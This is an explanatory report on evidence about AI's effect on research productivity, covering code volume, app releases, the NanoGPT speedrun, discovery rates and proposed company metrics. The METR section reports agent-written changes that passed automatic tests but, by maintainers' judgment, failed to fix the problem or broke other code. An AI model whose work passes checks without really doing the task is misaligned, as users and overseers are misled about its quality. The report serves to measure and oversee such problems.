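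An elasticity of 0.25 may understate how easily researchers can replace other work with code. With that elasticity in Kwa's model, AI would have to make coding about 270 times as fast to explain Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code. It seems more likely that the elasticity is higher at Anthropic, that much of the extra code is worth little, or both.

The number of new apps has risen on most of the four software marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, most sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

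Release counts are an imperfect measure because one release can contain many more improvements than another. The data also leave out software that companies build only for themselves, which is closer to most research code. A researcher's test program may never be released, even if it produces an important finding.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Automatic tests can do some of the checking, but they don't catch everything a reviewer would. In March, METR (2026) reported an experiment in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to check whether an agent has fixed a real software problem. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

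The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers would have merged 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

They gave three main reasons:

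- **Code quality:** the change was too wordy or didn't follow the project's standards.
- **Damage to other code:** it fixed the problem but broke something else.
- **Core functionality:** it didn't fix the problem, although it passed the tests.

In a research script that someone will use only once, the last problem matters far more than the first.

METR's result helps explain how an agent can score well on a benchmark and still leave its user with a lot of work. But METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

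### Which ideas agents contributed to NanoGPT

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record comes with its code and usually an explanation, so people can examine both the size of the progress and the ideas behind it.

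In April, METR (2026) used Claude Code to help classify each record by how deep the idea was and where it came from. A shallow idea might be upgrading a software library, while a deep one is new or comes from an unexpected field. METR also separated ideas that contributors imported directly, adapted from earlier work, or invented for the contest. It names only one breakthrough, Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training that developers later used for much larger models.

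Four records named an AI agent alongside a human contributor.

| Agent | Main change |
|---|---|
| Hiverge | Changed how the training is divided between chips and how some layers connect |
| Locus | Combined steps in calculating the model's error |
| Aster | Made code on the graphics chips use memory more efficiently |
| Station | Raised the minimum learning rate and added training on short sequences |

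METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. Station also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

This doesn't show that agents can't have deep ideas. Contributors invented the idea behind about a third of the records after the first 20, so four of those records picked at random would include no invented ideas about 20% of the time. Nobody knows how much the human co-contributors directed the agents or how many attempts failed. Shallow ideas can also be valuable. Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times as fast, and the deeper ones made it about 1.5 times faster again.

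In July, METR (2026) compared the cost of progress by agents and people. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It then ran agents starting from one of the March records. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made some, but agents were better value than people only on budgets up to about $3,000, enough for a gain of about 1.2%. METR thought the contest's maintainers would accept about 70% of the best models' changes. It didn't test people and agents working together, which could be more productive than either alone.

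Newer models have done better in a related contest that mainly allows changes to the training method and its settings. The company Prime Intellect ran this test itself. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May, after about 10,000 runs, agents needed 2,930 training steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. By the time of Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the human record was 2,600 steps, and the best agent, running Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726. Agents can therefore get close to strong human results on a narrow, well-scored problem, but the human record has kept improving.

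### Whether discoveries have accelerated

If AI is making researchers much more productive, discoveries should eventually become more frequent. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such an increase in public records of software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The increase was clearest for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use.

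| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

AI credits account for much of the rise for cURL and OpenSSL, but little of it for Firefox and Microsoft. People may not have reported their use of AI, or may have spent more on ordinary searches because they feared AI-assisted attacks. Many of the new findings are minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21.

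Mathematics has probably accelerated too, but the change is harder to measure. New preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, one of them through a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. METR considers this weak evidence of acceleration because mathematicians solve few listed problems in any year.

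METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress across seven series, including the NanoGPT contest, file compression and the chess program Stockfish, which has improved at a steady rate of about 50 rating points a year. This is surprising because most of these problems have a clear score, and agents did well on such problems in Anthropic's trials. People may have spent less on using AI for these problems, or there may be few easy improvements left. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, so public data could miss the acceleration most relevant to AI research.

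Counts of papers can also be misleading when papers gain co-authors. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the number of papers per author has risen since November 2022, but mostly because papers have more co-authors. If three people who each used to write one paper start putting all three names on every paper, each now has three papers, but the group has still written only three. Brand also found that papers don't contain more results than before, as measured by figures, tables and theorems.

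### What companies would have to record

Most of these gaps come from missing records of what happens between an agent's output and a finished result. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI companies, several of which would help fill these gaps.

| What nobody can tell now | What companies could record |
|---|---|
| Where the time saved by AI goes | Hours researchers spend on each activity, logged automatically |
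| Whether review catches AI's mistakes | The share of AI-written code and analyses with defects, for each level of review |
| Whether safety research gains as much as other research | Regular staff surveys, compared across teams and tasks |
| How much AI influences major decisions | AI's role each time the company sets research priorities, starts a major training run or releases a model |

Chan and colleagues consider the record of defects the hardest to keep, because companies would have to track each piece of work and how closely people reviewed it. The record could also be misleading, because if people review the riskiest work most carefully, that work may have the most defects even though the review helped. Companies could avoid this by choosing some work at random for a closer check. Time logs raise privacy concerns, and Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share sensitive figures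 only with auditors or governments.

Bodkin and colleagues object that defects appear only after the damage is done, and that none of these metrics sets a point when a company should stop. They propose audits in which independent examiners choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If nobody on the team understands an important part, development of that work would stop until someone does.
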